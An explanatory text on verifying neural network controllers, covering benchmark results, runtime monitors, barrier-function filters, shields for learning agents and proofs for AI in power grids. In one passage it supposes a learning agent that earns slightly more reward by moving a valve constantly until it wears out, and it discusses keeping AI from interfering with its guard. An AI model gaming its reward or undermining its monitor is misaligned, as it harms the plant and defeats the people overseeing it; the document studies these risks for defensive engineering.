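Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, connected network verification to the motion of the aircraft. They started from a *control envelope*, a hybrid program that permits every action passing certain tests, like the braking car's program with its condition OK(p, v). Other researchers had already proved in differential dynamic logic that an envelope for collision avoidance is safe for unlimited time. The method then has three steps:

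1. A program turns the envelope into a formula that determines, for any state and action, whether the envelope permits the action.
2. A verifier searches the states that satisfy the envelope's invariant for one where the network chooses a forbidden action.
3. If it finds none, the network only ever does what the envelope permits, so the envelope's safety proof applies to the network.

For the braking car, a counterexample would be a position and speed with v² ≤ 2b(m − p) at which the network accelerates although OK(p, v) is false. Both conditions contain v², but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that approximates each curve with straight pieces, passes the linear problems to an existing verifier, and checks any apparent counterexample against the original curves. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear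 wherever the same units stay on. They divided the collision-avoidance problem into about 19,000 queries, where simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

They applied the tool to networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. These are relatives of the ACAS Xu networks, with 270 units each and a separate network for each previous advisory. The other aircraft flies level, and the tool covers the full range of inputs for that situation:

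| Previous advisory | Result | Run time | Regions with counterexamples | First found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
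| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network switches the advice to a descent of at least 1,500 feet a minute. Six seconds later, the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision. In general, a counterexample shows only that the network broke the envelope's rules, which may be stricter than necessary, but here following the rules would have prevented the near-collision.

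The two safe results are narrow. They do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search with a climbing or descending intruder found counterexamples for these networks too. The result for "do not climb" also required the exact check, because the linear approximation alone produced false alarms.

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space because it couldn't cope with certain unlikely gusts. Good average performance had hidden this failure, and they discovered it only through verification, which supports the case for proofs.

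### Why exact bounds can still fail in a loop

This method needs an envelope already proved safe. Without one, a tool can track the network and the plant together, step by step, but that requires more than bounds on the network's output.

Suppose a state x changes to x + u at each step, and the network computes u = −x/2, so the state halves each time. If x starts between −1 and 1, a verifier correctly bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives −1.5 to 1.5, which is wider than the range x started in. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed range is about ±58. Every bound on the network was exact, but adding the ranges ignored the fact that u is negative whenever x is positive.

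Closed-loop tools therefore represent the control input u as a formula in the state x plus an error term, rather than only as a range of values. CORA uses a curved generalisation of zonotopes. A newer tool, CROWN-Reach, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with polynomial approximations of the plant's motion.

ARCH-COMP has a category for closed loops with neural controllers. Samuel Sasaki and colleagues report its 2026 results in the workshop proceedings that Geretti and colleagues edited. Four tools took on 12 benchmarks with between 2 and 12 state variables. CORA's results include these:

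| System | State variables | Hidden units | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 100 | 5 s | Proved in 3 s |
| Quadrotor drone reaching a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| The same robot, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | Undecided after 95 s |

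Several benchmarks have more than one version, which makes 23 problems in all. CORA proved 14, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided, so it settled 91 per cent. However, its proof about balancing a pole on a cart covers less than 3 per cent of the required starting states by volume, because CORA's developers shrank each of four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width. Without that proof, the share settled falls to 87 per cent. The developers also tuned the tool for every benchmark.

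Those percentages apply to small problems and short periods. The longest period is 40 seconds, in the docking problem, where CORA's reachable set grew out of control. Teuber and colleagues point out that a cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip is.

The two robot controllers have the same architecture, but developers trained one on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified that one about 180 times faster than the other. Choosing a network that is easy to verify may therefore help as much as building a better verifier.

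### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The VNN-COMP competition concerns networks without a plant. In 2026 it had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

That figure overstates what verifiers can do. For VGG-16, the verifier checks whether small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel, can change its label. Under such small changes, most units stay on or stay off, so the verifier has few cases to split. A controller's specification, however, has to cover every state the system may be in. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues judged that their 270 units were at the frontier for verifying properties over a network's whole input space.

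The competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points, even if that tool settles only a few of the problems, so the scores don't measure the share of problems solved. Some benchmarks also leave out problems that a basic method can solve, so their difficulty isn't typical of ordinary networks.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are the easiest networks to compare with frontier AI. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of two transformers that classify images and have around 70,000 parameters each. Their designers gave them only two or three layers and simplified them to make verification possible. They label about 60 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Some benchmarks with larger networks, of up to 68 million parameters, also include transformers, but those networks have only four or five inputs. Leading AI companies mostly keep the size of their models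 secret, but Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is nearly 15,000 times as many as the largest of those networks, and more than ten million times as many as either image classifier.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) therefore see severe problems of scale and specification in applying formal verification directly to foundation models. They propose keeping large models out of the trusted core of a control system and concentrating proofs on smaller components. This seems right, and it is less restrictive than it may appear, because few control loops need a language model. The drone's controller in ARCH-COMP, for example, has only 192 hidden units.

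### Networks that propose certificates

A neural network can also help with the proof. Lyapunov and barrier functions are hard to find but easier to check, so a network can propose one and a verifier can test it. If the verifier finds a state where a condition fails, developers add that state to the training data and retrain the network. They repeat this until the verifier accepts the function or they decide to stop.

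A simple example without a network is a weight on a spring with friction, which follows x′ = y, y′ = −x − y, where x is its position and y its velocity. Suppose the first proposal is V = x² + y². Its rate of change is −2y², which is zero whenever the weight is momentarily still, even if the spring is stretched, so the verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, y = 0. The next proposal, V = x² + xy + y², changes at the rate −(x² + xy + y²). This is negative everywhere except at x = y = 0, so the verifier accepts the proposal, and the weight provably settles to rest.

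Kaulen and colleagues describe a recent competition example in which a drone with six state variables moves in a vertical plane. Developers trained its controller and Lyapunov function together, and the 80 problems ask verifiers to confirm parts of the stability proof. The developers of α,β-CROWN report that a new technique can cut the running time for verifying learned Lyapunov functions by more than half, by discarding parts of the problem that the bounds have already settled and tightening the bounds on the rest. But to keep the problem within reach of ordinary verifiers, the example uses a small neural network that approximates the drone's equations of motion. The resulting certificate applies only to that approximation. To extend it to the original equations, let alone a real drone, someone would also have to bound the approximation error.

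Six variables is still far fewer than a power grid has. Another VNN-COMP benchmark for learned certificates has two to six variables. Teuber and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had fully verified such certificates for continuous-time systems only with very simple linear controllers.

### Joining the two halves of a proof

The thermostat's proof had two parts. One established a property of the network, with its limits of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other showed that any controller with this property keeps the room in range. Teuber and colleagues used separate programs for the two parts and joined the results by hand, so a mismatch between the statements could have gone unnoticed.

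*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) presents Vehicle, a language that automates the connection. An engineer writes the property the network must satisfy once, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, a query for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement for an interactive theorem prover, the same kind of program as KeYmaera X. Vehicle supports the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

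Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind changes by at most 1 unit and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The network N receives the current sensor reading s and the previous one r, and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. The required property is

|N(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25

Marabou checks that the trained network has this property. In each of the four provers, Daggitt and colleagues prove by induction that a car whose controller has the property never leaves the road. If developers retrain the network, they only need to rerun Marabou. The team used the same approach in Rocq for a drug-dosing device, modelling the drug's concentration in continuous time.

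Isabelle/HOL takes Marabou's result as an assumption and Imandra takes it as an axiom. Neither checks it, so a bug in Marabou could make the final theorem false for the actual network. Imandra has a verified checker for proofs that Marabou can produce, and Daggitt and colleagues plan to use that checker.

Such bugs are a realistic concern. In VNN-COMP, a wrong answer loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10. One benchmark contains only networks with hidden counterexamples, so any verifier that declares one of them safe is probably faulty. Ladner and colleagues also report that Vibecheck, the second-placed tool of 2026, was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Independently checkable proofs would be especially valuable when a verifier is written this way.

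### Real numbers and the numbers in a computer

Most verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, but computers run them with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, often about seven. This rounding means the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two computers that order the operations differently can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network.

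This makes it hard even to judge a competition. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly, and ran every counterexample on the same version of the same software. If the output missed the limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the result no longer counted as evidence against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the software.

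Rounding can also make a verifier's bounds slightly wrong, as it can with reachability tools. PyRAT's developers say the tool, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The description of α,β-CROWN includes no such claim.

A safety margin is often enough to handle rounding errors. The thermostat's network outputs at least 0.925 where the proof needs 0.7, so rounding makes no difference if someone has shown that the error is at most 0.0001. Margins help less in ACAS Xu, because the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Where two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn. A proof has to show either that both advisories are safe there or that the gap between the scores is larger than any possible rounding error.

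## Can a verified guard make an unverified AI safe?

It is hard to prove that a property holds for every possible input to a neural network controller with more than a few hundred units. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and check each of its commands during operation, an approach aerospace engineers call runtime assurance. The AI is the main controller, and a runtime monitor checks whether each of its commands meets a stated condition. When the monitor rejects a command, a simple, verified backup controller takes over. The proof covers only the monitor, the backup and the plant, so it doesn't get harder as the AI gets larger.

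### From sorting lists to flying aircraft

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement as the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They restrict the fast program to rearranging the list, so it can't add, change or delete items, and they set a timer. If the program finishes in time, a quick check shows whether the list is in order. If it is late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

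A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the command would leave the plant in a state that the simple controller can handle. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller can stabilise. The second controller is based on the control rules of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years.

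Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA describes the same three components as one possible form of a cyber-physical application. It calls for certifying their combined behaviour against specifications for safety, robustness and performance. Performance is the hardest to certify because it depends on the particular AI's choices, as the braking car's arrival at its goal does. If engineers don't know how the AI will choose, they can at best prove a minimum level of performance based on the backup.

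### What has to be proved

Call a state *recoverable* if the backup, starting there, keeps the plant safe forever under every disturbance the model allows. The monitor may accept a command only if the plant is certain to stay safe until the next check and to be in a recoverable state when it comes. The proof is again an induction:

1. The plant starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the monitor accepts a command, the plant is in a recoverable state at the next check, because that is the condition for accepting it.
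3. If the monitor rejects a command, the backup acts. It can keep the plant safe forever from where it is, so every state it passes through is also recoverable.

For the braking car, the backup is the brake, and the recoverable states are those with v² ≤ 2b(m − p). The monitor's condition is OK(p, v), which at 20 metres a second required 42.8 metres of clear road.

*SOTER*, a programming framework for robots (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), requires the system to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to gain control. Checking only that nothing bad will happen before the next check isn't enough, because a car could pass that test when it is already too close to the wall to stop.

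There are several ways to find the recoverable states. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a Lyapunov function to identify a region from which the backup is guaranteed to return a motor-balanced pendulum to its upright position. The region may omit some recoverable states but includes no unrecoverable ones. For a wheeled rover, they instead set limits on speed and distance to obstacles, because equations covering every dangerous situation are hard to write. Zheng and colleagues point to a third option, calculating reachable sets while the system is running, within the time available for each decision.

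Some monitors predict a single future state from a nominal model, as in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026). Such a prediction supports a proof only with an added margin for everything that could push the plant off the predicted path.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. Desai and colleagues define a smaller, safer region inside the safe one, and the backup keeps control until the plant is inside it. For the car, the backup might take over at 42.8 metres but return control only at 50 metres. Without a gap between the two thresholds, control could switch back and forth many times a second. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a plant unstable.

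Finally, the AI must not be able to interfere with the guard. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple software, and that the simple software always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues run the two on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, and the monitor, the backup, the sensors and the actuators belong to the other. If the network's answer comes late, the monitor can treat it as a bad answer and switch to the backup.

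### Filtering a command instead of rejecting it

Switching to a backup is abrupt. A barrier-function filter instead changes the AI's command as little as possible. It uses the barrier functions from safety proofs to limit the controller's commands during operation.

Suppose an AI controls the flow of water into a tank. The level x changes at the rate u − 0.5 metres a minute, where u is the inflow and 0.5 is the steady outflow. The level must stay at or below 10 metres. Let h = 10 − x be the space left. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than 0.2h a minute, which means

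u ≤ 0.5 + 0.2(10 − x)

If the AI's command is within this limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter cuts it to the limit:

| Level (m) | AI's command (m/min) | Limit (m/min) | Command sent to the valve (m/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At 10 metres the permitted inflow equals the outflow, so the level can't rise any further. If the AI commands 1.5 continuously from a level of 9 metres, the tank overflows after one minute without the filter. With the filter, the space left shrinks as e^(−0.2t) but never reaches zero. It is 37 centimetres after five minutes and 14 centimetres after ten.

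The filter works only if, at every moment, at least one available command meets the limit. Here, closing the valve completely always does, so it acts as the backup, although no separate controller does it. But if heavy rain could add 0.8 metres a minute, the level would rise even with the valve shut, and no filter could prevent an overflow.

The factor, here 0.2, determines how cautious the filter is. At 0.2, the filter starts cutting a command of 1.5 when the tank is half full, whereas with a factor of 1 it would leave that command alone until the level reached 9 metres. But the larger factor leaves less time to react. If the valve holds each command for a fixed interval, the tank is safe with intervals of up to five minutes at a factor of 0.2, but only up to one minute at a factor of 1.

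### Shields and learning agents

Guards are especially useful in reinforcement learning, because an agent without one may have to crash to learn to avoid crashing. A *shield* is a guard that restricts the agent's actions so that it can't violate a specification, typically written in temporal logic, even while learning.

For a system with finitely many states, a program can compute the shield. It starts with the set of all safe states and deletes any state where every action might lead out of the set. It repeats this until no such state is left. In each remaining state, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in the set.

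A delivery drone, for example, must never run out of charge away from its base. Each move or pause uses one unit of charge, or two in a headwind. Flying home from a distance of d moves can take 2d units, so the computation keeps only the states with at least that much charge. If the drone is 3 moves out with 9 units, the shield forbids another move outward, because that could leave it 4 moves out with 7 units when it might need 8. The shield allows waiting, because the drone would still have at least 7 units and need at most 6 to get home. The agent can choose among the allowed actions and learn which one earns the most reward.

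Fulton and Platzer do the same for systems with continuous physics. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, starts from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic, such as the one for the braking car. The ModelPlex tool turns the proved model into conditions that a computer can check during operation, and proves that the translation is correct. At each step, the agent chooses only among actions that these conditions allow. They prove that the agent will not enter an unsafe state, either while learning or while following the policy it learned, as long as the equations of motion are accurate.

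ModelPlex also produces a monitor that checks the equations against sensor readings. When they disagree, the method lifts the restriction and lets the agent take any action, because the proof no longer gives any reason to prefer the actions it had shown to be safe under the model. A refined version rewards the agent for bringing the plant back to where the model fits. This worked quickly in experiments, but it comes with no guarantee. For many plants, a fixed emergency action would probably be a better default than free exploration.

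### A filter tested on real drones

Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, tested a barrier-function filter in work for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Small drones in a cage mimicked one spacecraft inspecting another. In most of the tests, one metre in the cage stood for 65 metres in space. The controllers were neural networks with two layers of 256 units. Training rewarded them for inspecting 99 points on the other craft and penalised them for using fuel, but imposed no safety limits.

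The filter enforced six limits at once by choosing the permitted command closest to the network's. The craft had to stay at least 10 metres from the other craft's centre and within 1,000 metres of it, slow down as it approached, and not exceed 1 metre a second along any of three axes. At 50 metres away, it could move at only about 0.3 metres a second.

Dunlap and colleagues flew one network with and without the filter. They report that the filter intervened "frequently", mostly to enforce speed limits, but give no numerical rate. With the filter, the network did worse at its main task, inspection, and left some points uninspected. It did better at its secondary task, saving fuel, using the equivalent of 10 metres a second less total change in speed.

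In another test, Dunlap and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that steered straight at the other craft. When the filter used simulated positions, the simulated craft stopped at 10 metres. When it used measurements of the real drone, the craft crossed into the forbidden zone and then hovered around its edge. Similarly, the tank filter could let the water rise to 10.3 metres and stay there if the level sensor read 0.3 metres too low. They suggest adding a margin for disturbances, which should work if someone can say how large the disturbances are. The tests all had the same starting point, so they show how a filter can fail but not how often.

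The guard with the longest service record overrides human pilots. The US Air Force fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014. The system contains no machine learning, but the pilot it overrides is at least as hard to verify as a neural network. The aviation industry is now extending the idea to AI. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industry standard for guarding complex functions in unmanned aircraft. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presents a Collins demonstration in which a monitor chose between a neural network's plan for avoiding another aircraft and a backup plan. The test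 cases included a deliberately defective network, but the slides give no success rates.

### When the guard needs AI to see

The F-16's guard has an easier task than a self-driving car's, because the ground doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance. A car's guard has to detect pedestrians, and the best systems for that use machine learning, so the guard depends on the kind of software it was meant to protect against.

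Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assuredly guarded if neither the guard's perception nor its decisions use AI. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation can locate the aircraft, and conventional guidance can turn it back. A self-driving car whose guard relies on learned perception is unassuredly guarded, however carefully engineers have proved the rest.

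Suppose an AI issues a dangerous command in one situation in a thousand, and there is a one in a thousand chance that its guard contains any fault. The chance of an accident in a given situation is then at most one in a million. The two probabilities can be multiplied because a guard without faults catches every dangerous command. That reasoning doesn't apply if the guard relies on a learned pedestrian detector, because nobody can credibly claim that the detector has no faults, only that it rarely fails. If the AI and the guard each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, they may miss the same ones, for example in fog, so together they could still miss one in a thousand.

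A larger safety margin doesn't help when a sensor system misses an object entirely. The tank's filter can allow for a sensor that is wrong by up to 0.3 metres, but a camera system that overlooks a pedestrian gives no position to which a margin could be added. Desai and colleagues avoid this problem in their drone study by assuming that the drone's state estimates are accurate within known bounds and that every obstacle is fixed and known in advance.

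One reply is to give the guard a simpler view of the world, as in automatic emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this as a partial solution because forward collisions are only part of the problem. They cite a classification of human drivers' accidents with 37 categories. A self-driving car can also cause harm without hitting anything, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

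Engineers can also use different kinds of sensors and algorithms, which makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception itself and lets the learned and safety components cooperate. The most convincing reply is to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it doesn't need sophisticated perception. This gives up some of what people wanted from the AI, but it makes a real guarantee possible. This approach also suits plants such as tanks and generators, where instruments measure the important quantities directly.

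### Plants that cannot stop, and guards that interfere too much

Some plants, such as power grids and aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop. The theory requires only that the backup keep the plant safe, not that it stop the plant. The 777's second controller, for example, keeps the aircraft flying. So the backup for a plant that can't stop safely may be the controller that operators use today. But someone has to prove which states that controller can recover from, and a long service record doesn't prove that.

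Designers also need a plan for when the guard itself fails. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a hazard analysis of a neural flight controller, relies on a human pilot to take over. That is reasonable for a test flight with a safety pilot on board, but not for control loops that run in milliseconds.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) accepts that the safe controller may perform worse than the one it replaces. Unnecessary interventions can also be dangerous. If a car's monitor checks ten times a second and raises one false alarm per million checks, the car will brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving, sometimes on a motorway. The F-16 system limits such interference by acting only after a pilot would normally have pulled up. A backup controller that can recover from more states also helps,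 because it lets the monitor wait longer. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the main controller may also have to avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the emergency brake.

### Harm that the specification leaves out

A guard checks commands one at a time, but in the model, the commands it permits can't add up to harm that the specification covers. The induction applies to sequences of any length, so no series of permitted commands will overfill the tank.

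The guard does not protect against harm outside the specification. Suppose the tank's valve is built for 100,000 movements, and the AI moves it every ten seconds. Every command keeps the water level within its limit, but the valve wears out in less than twelve days. If it then sticks open, the guard can no longer prevent an overflow. A learning agent could easily learn to do this if frequent adjustments earned it slightly more reward.

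Engineers can fix this problem by adding the number of valve movements to the state and setting a daily limit on them. The same method works for water use, battery charge and anything else they can count. But somebody has to think of each quantity in advance, and each addition makes the model and the proof larger. The list is manageable for an AI that controls one valve, but much longer for AI agents that plan over many steps and use other software. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) warns that such agents' errors can accumulate and that some of their actions can't be undone. It surveys agents in power systems, vehicles and robotics, high-performance computing and communication networks, and finds little integration of formal verification with runtime monitoring in any of these areas.

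## What has been proved about AI in power grids?

Nearly all proofs about AI in power grids use one of two models. The power-flow equations describe a grid in steady state, when supply equals demand and nothing is changing. The swing equation describes how generators speed up or slow down after a disturbance, which changes the grid's frequency. Researchers have proved far more about neural networks with the first model than with the second, so most results concern the state a grid should settle into and don't establish whether it reaches that state safely.

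### Two models of a grid

A *bus* is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The voltage at each bus is a wave, with a magnitude and a timing called its phase angle. If a line with reactance X and negligible resistance joins two buses with voltages V₁ and V₂ and angles θ₁ and θ₂, the power flowing along it is

P = V₁V₂ sin(θ₁ − θ₂) / X

Similar equations cover reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. It matters for safety because it strongly affects voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage.

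Verifiers handle linear equations best, so engineers often simplify the power-flow equations. The *DC approximation*, which describes alternating current despite its name, fixes every voltage magnitude at its normal value and replaces the sine of the voltage angle difference across a line with the angle difference itself. When that difference is 30 degrees, the approximation overstates the flow by about 5 per cent.

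For a whole grid, the swing equation is

df/dt = f₀ (G − D) / (2HS)

where f is the frequency, f₀ its normal value, G generation, D demand and S the size of the system. The inertia constant H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning generators could supply a load of size S. Suppose a 30 GW system at 50 Hz has an inertia constant of 4 seconds and loses 1 GW of generation. The frequency falls at 50 × 1 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.21 Hz a second. Without any response, it reaches 49.2 Hz in about 3.8 seconds. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning mass, so replacing conventional generators with them can reduce inertia. Halving it would halve the time to 1.9 seconds.

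If batteries raise their output steadily from zero to 1 GW over T seconds, the average shortfall during that time is 0.5 GW, so the frequency falls by a total of 0.21 × T/2 Hz. It stays above 49.2 Hz if T is less than 7.7 seconds, or 3.8 seconds with half the inertia. This is a small proof about a closed loop, and it applies to any battery controller, learned or not, that follows the ramp. It assumes that the whole grid has one frequency and does not cover voltage.

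### Worst cases for optimal power flow

Operators regularly solve a problem called optimal power flow to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without breaking any limit on generators, lines or voltages. A trained neural network can approximate the solution much faster than a conventional solver can find it, but the network's answer may overload a line.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, worked out how bad such errors could get under the DC approximation. Their networks had three layers of 50 units. The inputs were the demands at each bus, which could vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of their maximum, and the outputs were generator settings. One generator, at the *slack bus*, made up any difference between supply and demand. Venzke and colleagues wrote each unit as exact on-or-off constraints and had an optimisation program search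 for the demands that caused the largest violation. They compared the results with the worst violation among 100,000 sampled cases:

| Buses | Worst generator violation, sampled (MW) | Proved (MW) | Worst line violation, sampled (MW) | Proved (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 52 | 271 | 37 | 120 |
| 57 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | 149 | 998 | 16 | 511 |
| 300 | 475 | 3,659 | 693 | 3,449 |

Each figure is an average over five trained networks. On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was more than 30 times the estimate from the samples, and the worst generator violation was 23.5 per cent of the grid's maximum demand. The 57-bus result is a safety certificate because it proves that no permitted demand overloads a line. On a laptop, tightening the bounds took 3.4 minutes on average, and finding the worst violations took 1.4 minutes.

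However, the proof has a gap. To save time, the method treats a unit as permanently on or off if it never switched in the samples, which was true of more than half the units. As described, the method excludes any demand pattern that would make one of those units switch, so the true worst case could be higher. Showing that those units can't switch anywhere in the permitted range would close the gap.

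The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range. For three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points off each end of the range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original value. Venzke and colleagues therefore suggest training a network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use. This is hard at the upper end, where operators most need reliable answers, because when demand exceeded 100 per cent, the problem often had no solution for the network to learn from.

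Two of the same researchers had earlier verified neural networks that classify a grid's operating state as secure or insecure. Such proofs can show that small changes to a given state don't change its label, but not that the label is correct.

### From the DC approximation to real voltages

The full AC equations made verification much harder. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt that couldn't compute the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid within five hours. The paper's method relaxed both the neural network's on-or-off choices and the quadratic power-flow equations into a single easier problem.

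By 2025, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, had bounds for grids of up to 793 buses. They used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the recent network-verification competitions, and added a quickly computed worst-case bound to the training objective, so that training itself reduced the provable violation. Their main networks predict the voltage at every bus, from which the other quantities follow by formula. These are the results for networks trained in this way:

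| Buses | Units in each of three layers | Voltage violation, at most | Generator violation, at most | Line limits | Time limit for the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 13% of normal voltage | 0.73 | Proved | 100 s |
| 118 | 100 | 38% | 2.32 | Not proved | 100 s |
| 300 | 150 | 37% | 17.20 | Not proved | 300 s |
| 793 | 250 | 35% | 4.66 | Not proved | 300 s |

The generator violations concern active power and are in the test cases' own unit, normally 100 MW, so 4.66 means 466 MW.

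Giraud and colleagues computed a worst-case bound for every operational constraint and say they have "successfully" verified them all, but most of the bounds allow large violations. On the 793-bus grid, the bound allows a voltage 35 per cent outside its limits, which would damage equipment or cut customers off. The bounds may be far above the true worst case. The worst voltage violation in 5,000 test cases on that grid was 5 per cent, so the true figure lies between 5 and 35 per cent. Without the worst-case term in training, the proved bound for the same grid was 53 times normal voltage, which is useless. Adding the term increased training time from 20 hours to 28.

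Violations of generator limits are the easiest to fix, because software can clip each setting to its limits. Software can't do this for voltages and line flows, because physics determines them.

A more serious problem is that the proof applies to the voltages the network predicts, which don't exactly match the demand it was given. On the 793-bus grid, the mismatch at individual buses averaged about 15 per cent for active power and 28 per cent for reactive power. The real grid would settle into a state that satisfies the actual demand, so its line flows would differ from the ones in the proof. Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that predict only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. That removes the mismatch, but their verifier can't analyse the solver, so it can't bound line flows. Using the solver also reduces the speed advantage over ordinary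 optimisation on this grid from about 60,000 times to 140 times.

A real grid's lines also go in and out of service, whereas Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed layout. *NNV3* (2026) presents a tool that can verify graph neural networks, whose structure follows the grid's buses and lines, when there is uncertainty about both. Its applications include power flow and predicting cascading failures. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (2025) extends worst-case analysis to choosing which lines to switch, and measures harm by how much demand the grid has to disconnect.

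### Repairing and checking each answer

Operators may not need a proof about the whole neural network if they can repair its outputs. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes neural networks followed by repair layers that turn any output into a feasible solution.

Suppose two generators have limits of 60 and 80 MW, demand is 100 MW, and a network proposes 50 and 30. The plan is 20 MW short, and the generators have 60 MW of unused capacity between them. A repair layer can raise each generator's output by a third of its unused capacity, to 53.3 and 46.7 MW. The total is now 100 MW, and neither generator exceeds its limit. This works for a network of any size, as long as the generators can meet demand at all. Line and voltage limits are harder to enforce with such a simple formula.

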